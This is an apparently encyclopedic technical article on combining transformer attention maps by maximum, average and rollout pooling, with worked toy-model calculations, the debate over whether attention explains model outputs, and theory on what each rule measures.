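# Maximum, average and rollout pooling of attention as attribution methods

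## Attention maps and the problem of combining them

Attention pooling is a family of methods for explaining the output of a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models and many image classifiers. For each input, a transformer computes many tables of weights, called attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the input draws on each other part. A pooling rule combines these maps into one, which people read as showing which words or image regions mattered. Maximum pooling keeps the largest weight found anywhere in the model, average pooling takes the mean, and attention rollout multiplies the layers' maps together. The three rules can give different results for the same computation, and researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output at all.

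### The parts of a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the original design. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer to images by cutting each image into square patches and treating the patches like words. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, becomes a sequence of 196 patches. Each place in a sequence, whether it holds a token or a patch, is called a position.

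The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which reworks the vector at each position separately. The attention part consists of several heads running side by side. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for that position. To update position $i$, it takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$, and turns the results into weights:

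$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The head's output at position $i$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.

The numbers $A_{ij}$ make up the head's attention map, with one row per receiving position and one column per source position. Every row sums to 1 because of the division in the formula, but columns need not. A position is called an attention sink if it has a large weight in nearly every row but its value vector contributes little. The sink is often the first token. Models that generate text apply a mask that sets the weight on later positions to zero, so the first token can attend only to itself, and early columns can receive weight from more rows than late ones.

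Information reaches the next layer through the residual connection as well as through attention. The layer adds its output to the vector that came in, so a position keeps its own content even when its row of the attention map puts all its weight on other positions. Attention maps don't show this. At the final layer, the prediction comes from a single position, the readout position. In text classifiers built on BERT, a widely used text encoder, and in the image model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, this is an extra token at the front of the input, usually written CLS. In a language model, it is the last token of the prompt.

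### Too many maps, and mixed positions

Every head in every layer produces its own map. The smallest image model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 maps per image, and the largest produces 512. A language model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 maps per input, and for a prompt of 500 tokens each map has 250,000 cells. Vaswani and colleagues noticed that individual heads learn different tasks, some apparently related to grammar. Because heads differ in this way, picking out one good-looking map more or less amounts to choosing the explanation by hand.

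Looking only at the readout position's row in the top layer, the last attention step before the prediction, is not enough because by then the columns no longer stand for single words. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this mixing in the 12-layer version of BERT. They computed how sensitive each vector inside the model was to each input token, and expressed the result as shares that add up to 100%. The median share of the token that started out at the vector's position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token had a larger share than the original one at about 30% of positions.

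Surprisingly, a linear map trained to recover the original tokens from the last layer's vectors still got 93% of them right. So the original token can be recovered from a vector even when most of the vector's content came from other tokens. A weight on the column "key" in layer 12 applies to this mixture, not to the word "key" alone.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, saw this effect in attention maps. They trained a six-layer transformer to read the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predict whether the coming verb is singular or plural. In the examples they plotted, the attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer, which they attributed to the vectors carrying similar information by that point. They proposed attention rollout, among other methods, to trace the mixing layer by layer back to the input. Maximum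 and average pooling instead treat column $j$ in every layer as though it still held input $j$. Brunner and colleagues had criticised earlier work that added up attention across layers for making the same assumption.

### Attribution, and three questions about a map

Attribution means giving each part of the input a score for how much the output depends on it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it narrowly as the problem of dividing the credit for one prediction among the $d$ parts of a model's input, with one number for each part. Explanation is broader and also includes examples, rules and what-if cases. They also argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions. For instance, scoring a word by its absence requires defining absence, such as by deleting the word or replacing it with a blank.

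A pooled attention map has the form of an attribution because its row for the readout position holds one number per input part. Whether those are the right numbers depends on what one wants to know: where the model attended, what information moved between positions, or what the output depends on.

Attention maps show exactly where the model attended, but they are a weaker guide to what information moved. Each weight multiplies a value vector, so a large weight moves very little if that vector is tiny or if several weighted vectors cancel out. Brunner and colleagues showed that some cancelling is unavoidable in long inputs. Each BERT head uses value vectors of length 64, so once the input has more than 64 tokens, the vectors cannot all be linearly independent, and some combinations of them add up to zero. Adding the coefficients of such a combination to a row of attention weights changes the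 map but not the head's output. With slightly longer inputs, this holds even if the new rows must be positive and sum to 1, so infinitely many maps give the same output.

BERT's middle layers put a lot of weight on SEP, a token that marks the end of a text segment. Subtracting the inert part from real attention maps removed this peak, which means the weight on SEP had almost no effect.

Dependence is a step further on. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, set out the geometry for a question with two possible answers. Let $z$ be the final vector at the readout position, after the model has rescaled it. The model's preference for one answer over the other, measured in log-odds, is the dot product $z \cdot v$, where $v$ is a fixed direction that belongs to the pair of answers. If removing a sentence shifts the final vector by $\Delta z$, the preference changes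 by

$$\Delta \ell = \Delta z \cdot v = \lVert \Delta z \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert \cos(\Delta z, v)$$

A sentence can therefore change the final state a great deal without changing the answer, if the shift is orthogonal to $v$. Attention maps don't depend on $v$ because the model computes them before applying it, so a pooled map for a given input is the same whichever answer one wants to explain.

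The direct way to find out what an output depends on is to remove something and run the model again. The resulting change in the output is the removal effect, and most tests of pooling rules compare a map with some form of it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution is faithful to the degree that its scores match the model's dependence on its inputs, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers repeatedly conflated the two, and that this can do harm. In its example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction.

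Nobody can check whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because that would require already knowing how the model reached its output, and anyone who knew that would not need the explanation. Suppose an image classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them. A map that highlights the dog would look more convincing than one that highlights the snow, even though only the second is faithful. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to improve users' decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is mistaken. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though the highlights have no connection to the model's reasoning.

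Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested attention maps on people, using only tasks where the weights agree well with other measures of importance. They concluded that the maps were not suitable for increasing trust and reliance. This finding is about readers, and it could occur whether or not the maps are faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also advised against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, because any explanation simplifies and so will fail on some input. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. This seems the right standard for pooling rules too, since a rule could be good enough on a small text classifier and useless on a chat model.

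### The dispute of 2019

The demand for better pooling grew out of an argument about single attention layers in older networks, most of them recurrent (they read a text word by word). Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the attention weight on each word with two other measures of its importance: the gradient (the sensitivity of the output to a small change in the word) and the effect of leaving the word out. On film reviews, the rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leaving words out, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Shuffling the weights, or replacing them with very different ones found by search, often barely changed the prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set weights to zero in trained classifiers until the decision changed. Zeroing the single largest weight usually did not change it. They also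 compared zeroing weights in order of gradient with zeroing them in order of attention. In every model that mixed context into its word vectors, the gradient order changed the decision first in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. They concluded that attention only "noisily predicts" importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but disputed the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set these by hand for each text, separately from the part of the network that computes attention, so they had not shown that any trained model would behave that way. Wiegreffe and Pinter managed to train whole models to give the same predictions with different attention, though the weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. They then used various sets of weights to guide a simple classifier that processes each word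 in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with ordinary learned weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones, so the learned weights do contain some information about which words matter. In their view, whether that counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible account or a faithful one.

The most useful result for pooling, which got less notice, is that attention's correlation with gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that handles each word separately. Serrano and Smith similarly found that, without context mixed in beforehand, attention generally ranked importance at least as well as gradients did. Attention was the worst guide to word importance when its weights applied to vectors that already blended many words, as they do in every transformer layer above the first.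 Rollout is meant to correct for this blending, but it does not account for value vectors or the direction $v$. Serrano and Smith also warned that attention with many heads, which they had not tested, might behave differently.

The dispute was never settled. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful scores for input tokens should use attention when saliency methods exist for that purpose. A 2023 survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models*, called the debate "unlikely to be resolved soon".

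More recently, Chlenski and colleagues pooled attention by mean, maximum and rollout in open language models answering yes-or-no questions. The pooled scores were very similar across models, with the median pair sharing 86 to 90% of the variation, depending on the rule. But under all three rules, one model's scores explained almost none of the variation in how another model's answer changed when a sentence was removed (a median of 0.5% or less). The removal effects themselves typically had about 40% of their variation in common across the open models. Because the test compares different models, it does not measure how well a map matches the removal effects in its own model. But a map that matched them closely should have predicted at least part of that shared 40%.

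## The three pooling rules and their variants

Let $A^{(l,h)}$ be the attention map of head $h$ in layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer. A pooling rule turns these maps into one matrix $R$, and input token $j$ gets the score $R_{rj}$, where $r$ is the readout position.

A toy model is enough to make the three rules disagree. It has two layers, two heads per layer and three tokens, a, b and c. It is causal, meaning that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, and the prediction comes from c. These are its attention weights:

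| Map | Attending token | Weight on a | Weight on b | Weight on c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head 1 | c | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, head 2 | c | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Layer 1, both heads | b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2, both heads | c | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Token a can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0, 0) in every map. Row b of layer 2 can be anything, because no later layer uses b.

### Maximum and average pooling

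$$R^{\max}_{ij} = \max_{l,h} A^{(l,h)}_{ij} \qquad\qquad R^{\text{avg}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{l,h} A^{(l,h)}_{ij}$$

Maximum and average pooling both stack all the maps and combine the weights one cell at a time. For c's attention to a, the four maps hold the weights 0.6, 0, 0 and 0, so the maximum is 0.6 and the average is 0.15. Doing the same for the other two cells gives (0.6, 0.5, 0.5) under maximum pooling and (0.15, 0.45, 0.40) under average pooling. A single head accounts for the whole difference in a's rank, which is first under maximum pooling and last under average pooling.

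Each row of the average sums to 1, like the rows that went into it, so 0.15 is a share of c's attention. A row of the maximum sums to at least 1, and here to 1.6, so 0.6 can't be read as a share.

Neither rule depends on the order of the layers, so swapping layers 1 and 2 would not change either result. Both rules also use only row c. In layer 1, b puts all its attention on a, and in layer 2, c attends to b, so some of what c takes from b may have come from a, but this indirect route does not affect either score.

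### Attention rollout

Rollout is meant to count such routes. Abnar and Zuidema start from the residual connection. If a layer did nothing except add attention-weighted vectors to the ones that came in, it would turn the matrix of vectors $V$ into $V + \bar{A}V = (\bar{A} + I)V$, where $\bar{A}$ is the layer's attention map and $I$ is the identity matrix, which links every position to itself with weight 1. The procedure has four steps:

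1. Average the heads within each layer to get $\bar{A}^{(l)}$.
2. Mix in the residual connection: $\hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(l)} + 0.5\,I$.
3. Multiply the layers together, with each later layer on the left: $R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}$.
4. Read row $r$.

PyHealth, an open-source library for models of health records, implements exactly these steps. The rows of each $\hat{A}^{(l)}$ sum to 1, so the rows of their product do too, and the scores are again shares.

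In the toy model, the mixing step changes c's averaged row in layer 1 from (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) to (0.15, 0.2, 0.65). Row b in layer 1 becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0), and row c in layer 2 becomes (0, 0.25, 0.75). The matrix product then multiplies the weights along each path from c down to an input token and adds the results. Two paths lead to a. One goes through b and contributes 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The other stays at c in layer 2 and attends to a in layer 1, contributing 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125. The total is 0.2375.

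| Rule | a | b | c | Ranked first | a's share once c is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 | b | 0.25 |
| Maximum | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | a | 0.55 |
| Rollout | 0.2375 | 0.275 | 0.4875 | c | 0.46 |

Each rule ranks a different token first. The last column excludes c, the readout position, because people often leave it out of the map. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021), for example, drops CLS and separators and keeps only the tokens from the actual input. Without c, average pooling favours b by three to one, rollout favours b only slightly, and maximum pooling still favours a.

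If b had attended to itself in layer 1 instead of to a, row c would not change under average or maximum pooling. Under rollout, a's score in that row would drop to 0.1125 and b's would rise to 0.40.

The rules show the same kind of disagreement on real models. In the language models that Chlenski and colleagues studied, average and maximum scores shared between 67 and 96% of their variation, while rollout scores shared at most 5.4% with either. They concluded that anyone who reports attention results has to say which rule produced them.

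Even "rollout" leaves something open, namely the 0.5 in step 2. It comes from rescaling $\bar{A} + I$ so that its rows sum to 1 again. Nobody measured how much attention adds to a vector compared with what the vector already held, and the derivation also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward part. The choice matters a lot in the toy model:

| Weight on the identity | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
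| 0 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 (standard) | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

Without the identity matrix, the order of the three tokens is reversed, so c ranks first under standard rollout mostly because of the assumption about the residual connection.

### Mixed pooling and head fusion

Attention can be pooled over heads with one rule and over layers with another. *Diffusion Instruction Tuning* (2025), which trains vision-language models to imitate the attention of an image generator, lists four combinations: maximum or mean over heads, with maximum or mean over layers. Two of these are plain maximum and plain average pooling, and the other two, which mix the rules, are not interchangeable.

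Suppose that one of two heads gives a link the weight 1 in both layers, while the other head always gives it 0. Taking the maximum over heads and then the mean over layers scores the link 1. Taking the mean over heads and then the maximum over layers scores it 0.5. Now suppose instead that both heads give the link 1 in the first layer and 0 in the second. The scores swap. Maximum-then-mean rewards a link that some head makes at every depth, and mean-then-maximum rewards a link on which all heads agree at one depth. (The toy model happens to hide this. Both versions give (0.3, 0.5, 0.5), with b and c tied for first place.)

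One could also average over layers first, head 1 with head 1 and head 2 with head 2, and then take the maximum. That seems hard to justify, because nothing in the architecture ties head 1 of one layer to head 1 of the next. However, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) report in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* that heads tend to keep their tasks from layer to layer, and that following a single head number through the model gave them good results. They caution that such results need careful interpretation, since every head has access to what all the heads below it computed. When Abnar and Zuidema study one head, they avoid the problem by multiplying that head's map by the rollout of the layers below, where all heads are pooled.

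The same choice exists inside rollout, where step 1 need not be an average. An app on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, draws rollout maps for image classifiers and lets the user fuse heads by mean, maximum or minimum. The minimum keeps a link only as far as every head makes it. With each row rescaled to sum to 1 after the mixing step, the toy model gives:

| Head fusion inside rollout | a | b | c |
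|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Mean (standard) | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

Fusing by maximum is enough to move a ahead of b.

### Discarding weights and rescaling rows

Small weights are numerous, and together they can outweigh the large ones. The Hugging Face app therefore has a discard ratio, which is the fraction of fused weights, starting from the smallest, that it sets to zero in each layer before adding the identity. The default is 0.9. For an image model with 196 patches and a CLS token, a fused map has 38,809 cells, and the default keeps about 3,900 of them, or 20 per row on average.

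The cut applies to the whole map at once, so a row with evenly spread attention can lose all its weights, while a row with a few strong weights keeps those. A position that loses all its weights passes through the layer as if it had attended to nothing. According to a comment in the code, CLS is exempt from the cut, but the code exempts only the weight of CLS on itself.

After a cut like this, or after fusing by maximum, rows no longer sum to 1 and the code must rescale them. The app's code mistakenly divides the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ by the sum of row $j$ instead of row $i$. With mean fusion and nothing discarded, all the sums are 1 and the mistake is harmless. At the default setting, the row sums lie between 0.5 and 1, so the code inflates some columns by up to a factor of two in every layer, especially for positions that lost most of their own attention. The result looks like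 any other rollout map, so it is worth testing an implementation on a three-token example before trusting it.

Normalisation is also an issue in text generators, where more paths lead to early tokens than to late ones. If every token in the toy model spread its attention equally over all the tokens it can attend to, c would attend equally to a and b, but rollout would still score a at 0.32 and b at 0.24. Abnar and Zuidema, whose tests used models without a causal mask, warned of this bias and advised correcting for the number of positions that can attend to each token. Metzger and colleagues state a more precise requirement for their own method, that all tokens should get equal scores if all attention weights are equal. Chlenski and colleagues list no such correction among their steps for rollout on language models, so much of their rollout scores may reflect only token position.

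### From a row to scores for words and sentences

An answer of several tokens has several readout positions, so their rows have to be combined. *RePPL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method for detecting made-up answers, first rescales every row of the pooled matrix to sum to 1. It then takes the rows from the end of the prompt onwards, keeps only the prompt's columns, and averages over the rows. The rescaling matters for maximum pooling, where rows with larger sums would otherwise count for more in the average.

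Tokens are often too small a unit, so Chlenski and colleagues scored sentences by adding up the weights of the tokens in each one. Under average pooling and rollout, the score is the share of the row that falls on the sentence. The score also grows with sentence length. If all tokens had equal weight, a sentence of 30 tokens would score three times as much as one of 10.

The toy model shows how much this step can affect the ranking. If a and b form one segment and c another, summing gives the first segment the higher score under all three rules (0.60 against 0.40 for average, 1.1 against 0.5 for maximum, 0.51 against 0.49 for rollout), which removes the disagreement between them. Taking the mean per token instead puts c ahead under average pooling and rollout, but leaves the first segment ahead under maximum pooling.

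Some PyHealth models attend over a patient's visits, each of which contains several diagnosis codes. Instead of pooling scores, the library then has to copy each visit's score to every code in it. Codes from the same visit therefore get the same score, whatever their real importance, and the scores no longer sum to 1.

For images, Chefer and colleagues arrange the patch scores in a square grid (14 by 14 for 196 patches) and enlarge it to the size of the picture by interpolation, which produces the smooth blobs in published maps. The Hugging Face app also divides each rollout map by its largest value, so the brightest spot is equally bright in every map and readers can't compare strengths between images.

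### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention flow alongside rollout. It uses the same graph, with a node for every position in every layer and the mixed weights $\hat{A}^{(l)}$ on the links, but treats the weights as capacities. An input token's score is the maximum flow between the readout position at the top and that token at the bottom, given that no link carries more than its capacity and every node in between passes on exactly what it receives. Standard maximum-flow algorithms compute this.

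A single path can therefore carry only as much as its narrowest link, whereas rollout multiplies all the links. In the toy model, the path from c through b to a has capacities 0.25 and 0.5 and can carry 0.25. The path that stays at c in layer 2 has capacities 0.75 and 0.15 and can carry 0.15. The two paths share no link, so their flows add and a scores 0.40. The same calculation gives b 0.45 and c 0.65. The tokens rank in the same order as under rollout, but their scores are closer together. The scores add up to 1.5 because each token's flow was computed separately, using the full capacities. Abnar and Zuidema likewise found that flow spread weight over a set of well-attended tokens, while rollout was more focused.

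One could instead run the algorithm once for all the inputs together. If c sends out as much as it can to all three inputs at once, the total is 1, but a's part can be anything from 0 to 0.40, because b and c can take up whatever a doesn't get. All of these solutions are equally good, and which one the algorithm returns depends on its implementation details.

In game theory, the Shapley value is a way to divide a group's payoff fairly. Each player gets what they add to the payoff, averaged over every order in which the players could have joined. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) that after a single run over the whole graph, the flow through each token in a layer is its Shapley value. Metzger and colleagues objected that tokens compete for capacity. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 to a third position, which can pass on only 0.5 in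 total. Either token alone could use up that capacity, so what one adds depends on whether the other is already there.

Metzger and colleagues run the algorithm separately for each token and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. As they note, this makes the flows Shapley values trivially. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) keep the single run in *Generalized Attention Flow*, but they found that it often has more than one solution in practice, so they add a penalty that grows without limit as a flow approaches its capacity. The penalty leaves exactly one best solution, and shrinking the penalty brings that solution as close to a true maximum as desired. Both fixes still divide up attention, so calling the scores Shapley values is not evidence that they match what the model's output depends on.

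The term "attention flow" can mislead, because *Diffusion Instruction Tuning* uses it to mean multiplying or adding the layers' maps cell by cell, which involves no flow algorithm. Adding the maps is average pooling without the final division. Multiplying them gives a link zero if any layer gives it zero. In the toy model, a would score 0 under multiplication, although c reaches it both directly and through b.

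### The additive update and RollPool

Chefer and colleagues returned to the problem in a second paper. Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, start from $R = I$ and update it at each layer, from the input upwards:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}^{(l)} R$$

The right-hand side equals $(I + \bar{A}^{(l)})R$, so each step is a product, as in rollout, although it is written as a sum. If $\bar{A}^{(l)}$ is the plain average over heads, each step is a rollout step without the factor 0.5, so the final matrix is the rollout matrix multiplied by $2^L$ and all rankings are the same.

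The method differs from rollout only in what goes into $\bar{A}^{(l)}$. Chefer and colleagues weight each head's map by gradients before averaging, which usually makes the entries small. The identity then counts for more than half of each step, by an amount that varies from row to row. For models in which text and image tokens attend to each other, they compensate by subtracting the starting identity from the accumulated $R$, rescaling each remaining row to sum to 1, and adding the identity back.

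Huang and colleagues use the additive update in RePPL under the name RollPool, with plain averages over heads and no gradients. Their formula is:

$$R^{(l)} = R^{(l-1)} + R^{(l-1)} \bar{A}_l, \qquad \bar{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Norm}_{\text{row}}\big(\text{Avg}_h(A_l) - I\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

As printed, this formula is not rollout, first because it multiplies the layers in the reverse of the original order. Each new layer goes on the right, so the product begins with layer 1 and ends with layer $L$. This product follows c's attention in layer 1 and then, in layer 2, the attention of the tokens c attended to. Information in the model travels the other way, because c in layer 2 reads what b took in during layer 1.

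Reversing the order in the toy model, and otherwise following standard rollout, gives a score of 0.15 for a if b attends to itself in layer 2, and 0.25 if b attends to a instead. However, b's attention in layer 2 cannot affect the prediction, while its attention to a in layer 1, which can, is left out of the calculation. The printed order would be correct if the layers were numbered from the output down, as in Chefer and colleagues' first paper, but Huang and colleagues do not indicate that they number them this way.

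The residual connection also gets too much weight. $\bar{A}_l$ already contains half an identity matrix, and the update adds a whole one. If we ignore the subtraction inside the brackets, the identity outweighs attention by three to one, whereas rollout weights them equally. This corresponds to the 0.75 row in the table of identity weights above, where c gets 72% of the score.

Subtracting the identity from an attention map makes the problem worse. Chefer and colleagues subtract it from the accumulated $R$, which contains an identity from the start. An attention map has no identity to remove, so each of its rows sums to zero after the subtraction. If the normalisation divides by the sum of absolute values, each position keeps five sixths of its weight on itself at every layer, however much it attended to itself. For the first token of a causal model, the row is all zeros and can't be normalised.

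The paper's code may well do something more sensible than the printed formula. If the code follows the formula, though, the RollPool scores are weak evidence about rollout as Abnar and Zuidema defined it. Huang and colleagues' main results use average pooling, so this problem doesn't affect them.

### Costs

All three rules need only one run of the model and no gradients, whereas removing each of 500 tokens in turn takes 501 runs. The rules do require the model's attention maps, which fast implementations of attention never store, so the Hugging Face app switches to a slower implementation.

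Average and maximum pooling use the least memory because they need only the readout row of each map. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads and a prompt of 500 tokens, those rows hold 512,000 numbers. Rollout also needs the other rows, because its paths pass through other positions, and the full maps hold 256 million numbers. At 8,000 tokens, they would hold about 65 billion, or 131 gigabytes at two bytes each, so in practice one averages each layer's heads as soon as the model has computed them and discards the separate maps.

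Abnar and Zuidema state that the computation required for rollout grows with $d \cdot n^2$, where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ the number of tokens. This holds for computing a single row by multiplying it down through the layers from the top. Computing the whole matrix by ordinary multiplication takes on the order of $n^3$ steps per layer.

The computation for attention flow grows as $d^2 \cdot n^4$, where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ the number of tokens. With 32 layers and 500 tokens, that is eight million times the figure for rollout. These are growth rates and not running times, but attention flow is also slow in practice, and Chefer and colleagues left it out of their experiments for that reason. Metzger and colleagues suggest shrinking the graph when time is limited, by skipping inner layers, averaging neighbouring layers into one, or merging the fragments of a word into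 a single node.

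## What theory says each rule measures

Rollout multiplies one matrix per layer. Expanding this product gives a sum over all the routes by which attention can link two positions. Average and maximum pooling use only the shortest routes, which causes much of the disagreement between the rules.

### Rollout as a sum over paths

Each factor in the rollout product is half identity matrix and half attention map. A path from the readout position down to the input therefore has two options in every layer: it can stay where it is, or it can take an attention step. Written out, with $\bar{A}^{(l)}$ again the head-averaged map of layer $l$, the product is

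$$R = \frac{1}{2^L}\Big( I + \sum_{l} \bar{A}^{(l)} + \sum_{l > m} \bar{A}^{(l)} \bar{A}^{(m)} + \dots + \bar{A}^{(L)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(1)} \Big)$$

The $2^L$ terms have equal weight, and $\binom{L}{k}$ of them contain $k$ attention steps. The rows of each term sum to 1, so paths with $k$ attention steps make up a share $\binom{L}{k}/2^L$ of every row. The number of attention steps therefore has the same distribution as the number of heads in $L$ tosses of a fair coin, with a mean of $L/2$. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version in which the probability of an attention step, $\lambda_l$, can differ between layers.

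The one-step term is the sum of the layers' averaged maps, which is $L$ times the average-pooled map, so rollout contains average pooling with weight $L/2^L$. That weight is 50% in the two-layer toy model, 9% for 6 layers, 0.3% for 12, and less than 0.000001% for 32. At 12 layers, 85% of the total weight is on paths with four to eight attention steps, so rollout in a deep model mostly counts indirect links rather than the direct links that average pooling counts.

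Even in the toy model, two-step paths supply 0.1625 of a's rollout score of 0.2375. (Steps and moves between positions are not quite the same thing, because a token can attend to itself. If heads mostly do that, a path with six attention steps may change position only once.)

How does this sum compare with what a network computes? Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, derived an exact path sum for networks that have attention layers and residual connections but no feed-forward parts. Leaving out constant terms, the final states are

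$$X^{(L)} = \sum_{\text{path}} P_{\text{path}} \, X \, W_{\text{path}}$$

where a path now also names the head it uses in each layer. $P_{\text{path}}$ is the product of those heads' attention maps. $W_{\text{path}}$ is the product of their value weights and output weights, the latter being the learned matrix that turns a head's result into an addition to the position's state.

Rollout keeps $P_{\text{path}}$ and replaces $W_{\text{path}}$ with the positive number $1/(2^L H^k)$, where $k$ is the number of attention steps in the path. This is correct if every head copies what it reads at equal strength. But a trained $W_{\text{path}}$ can shrink a vector to zero or reverse it, so a path with large attention weights may have no effect on the answer or make it less likely.

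Dong and colleagues also tested which path lengths matter. They trained six-layer transformers to memorise random labels, to sort letters and to find the convex hull of a set of points. They then made predictions using only random samples of paths of the same length. Predictions from one-step paths had accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks. Those from long paths were little better than guessing, and the path with no attention steps carried no useful information.

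Six-layer rollout puts 89% of its weight on paths of two or more steps, so for these models average pooling covers the more useful paths. I would be cautious about extending this to language models, since the models tested were tiny and the test used each path length in isolation.

### One-step rules: the average and the peak

Average pooling adds up all the one-step paths with equal weight, and maximum pooling keeps only the strongest one. In a model with 144 heads, a link that gets 0.9 from one head and nothing from the others scores 0.9 under maximum pooling and 0.006 under average pooling. If every head gives it 0.9, it scores 0.9 under both.

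Adding a head can never lower a maximum, so larger models tend to have higher maximum scores everywhere, including on links that don't matter. Suppose each head has a 1% chance of putting a large weight on some irrelevant link, independently of the others. The chance that at least one head does so is 76% with 144 heads and nearly 100% with 1,024. Duplicating a head doesn't change the maximum, but average pooling counts that head twice.

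Neither rule uses the value or output weights, and in a small enough model one can calculate what that omits. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, studied a text classifier with a single attention layer, $K$ heads and no residual connection. Its score $f$ is the average of the heads' outputs after a final set of weights $w_i$ for each head. If $\alpha_t^{(i)}$ is the attention of head $i$ from CLS to token $t$, the gradient of the score with respect to that token's vector $e_t$ is

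$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i} \alpha_t^{(i)} \Big[ W_v^{(i)\top} w_i^{\top} + \frac{w_i \big( v_t^{(i)} - \bar{v}^{(i)} \big)}{\sqrt{d}} \, W_k^{(i)\top} q^{(i)} \Big]$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the value and key weights, $q$ is the query of CLS and $\bar{v}$ is the attention-weighted mean of the value vectors. The first part in the brackets is the effect of changing what the head reads from the token. The second is the effect of changing how much attention the token attracts.

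Attention multiplies both parts, so we should expect some correlation with gradients. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the average over heads correlates with two common summaries of the gradient (its mean and the sum of its absolute values) while the maximum does not, but they warn that this may not hold in deeper models. The bracketed terms can have either sign, but attention weights are never negative, so a pooled map can't distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that opposes it.

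They obtained a similar result for LIME, a method that deletes random sets of words, runs the model on each shortened text and fits a linear model to the outputs. For long texts without repeated words, the LIME score of the word at position $t$ is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \frac{3}{2K} \sum_i w_i \big( \alpha_t^{(i)} v_t^{(i)} - \alpha_{\text{blank},t}^{(i)} v_{\text{blank},t}^{(i)} \big)$$

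where "blank" refers to the placeholder that replaces a deleted word. If $w_i v_t^{(i)} = 0$ in every head, the word's attention weight has no influence on the score, however large it is. The formula also shows that a removal effect depends on the placeholder: a word scores near zero if the placeholder would draw similar attention and carry a similar value.

### Contraction towards identical rows

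As more attention maps are multiplied together, the rows of the product tend to become identical, regardless of what the model learned. This happens because each row of a product $PQ$ is a weighted average of the rows of $Q$, and averages of the same rows resemble each other more than the rows themselves do.

The Dobrushin coefficient measures how far this has gone. For a matrix $P$ whose rows $p_i$ each sum to 1, it is half the largest total difference between two rows:

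$$\kappa(P) = \frac{1}{2} \max_{i,k} \sum_j |P_{ij} - P_{kj}|$$

The coefficient is 0 if all rows are equal and 1 if two rows put their weight on entirely different columns. For example, a matrix with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7) has a coefficient of 0.3. The coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients, so it approaches zero over many layers if each layer's coefficient stays well below 1. The rollout map is then nearly the same for every readout position.

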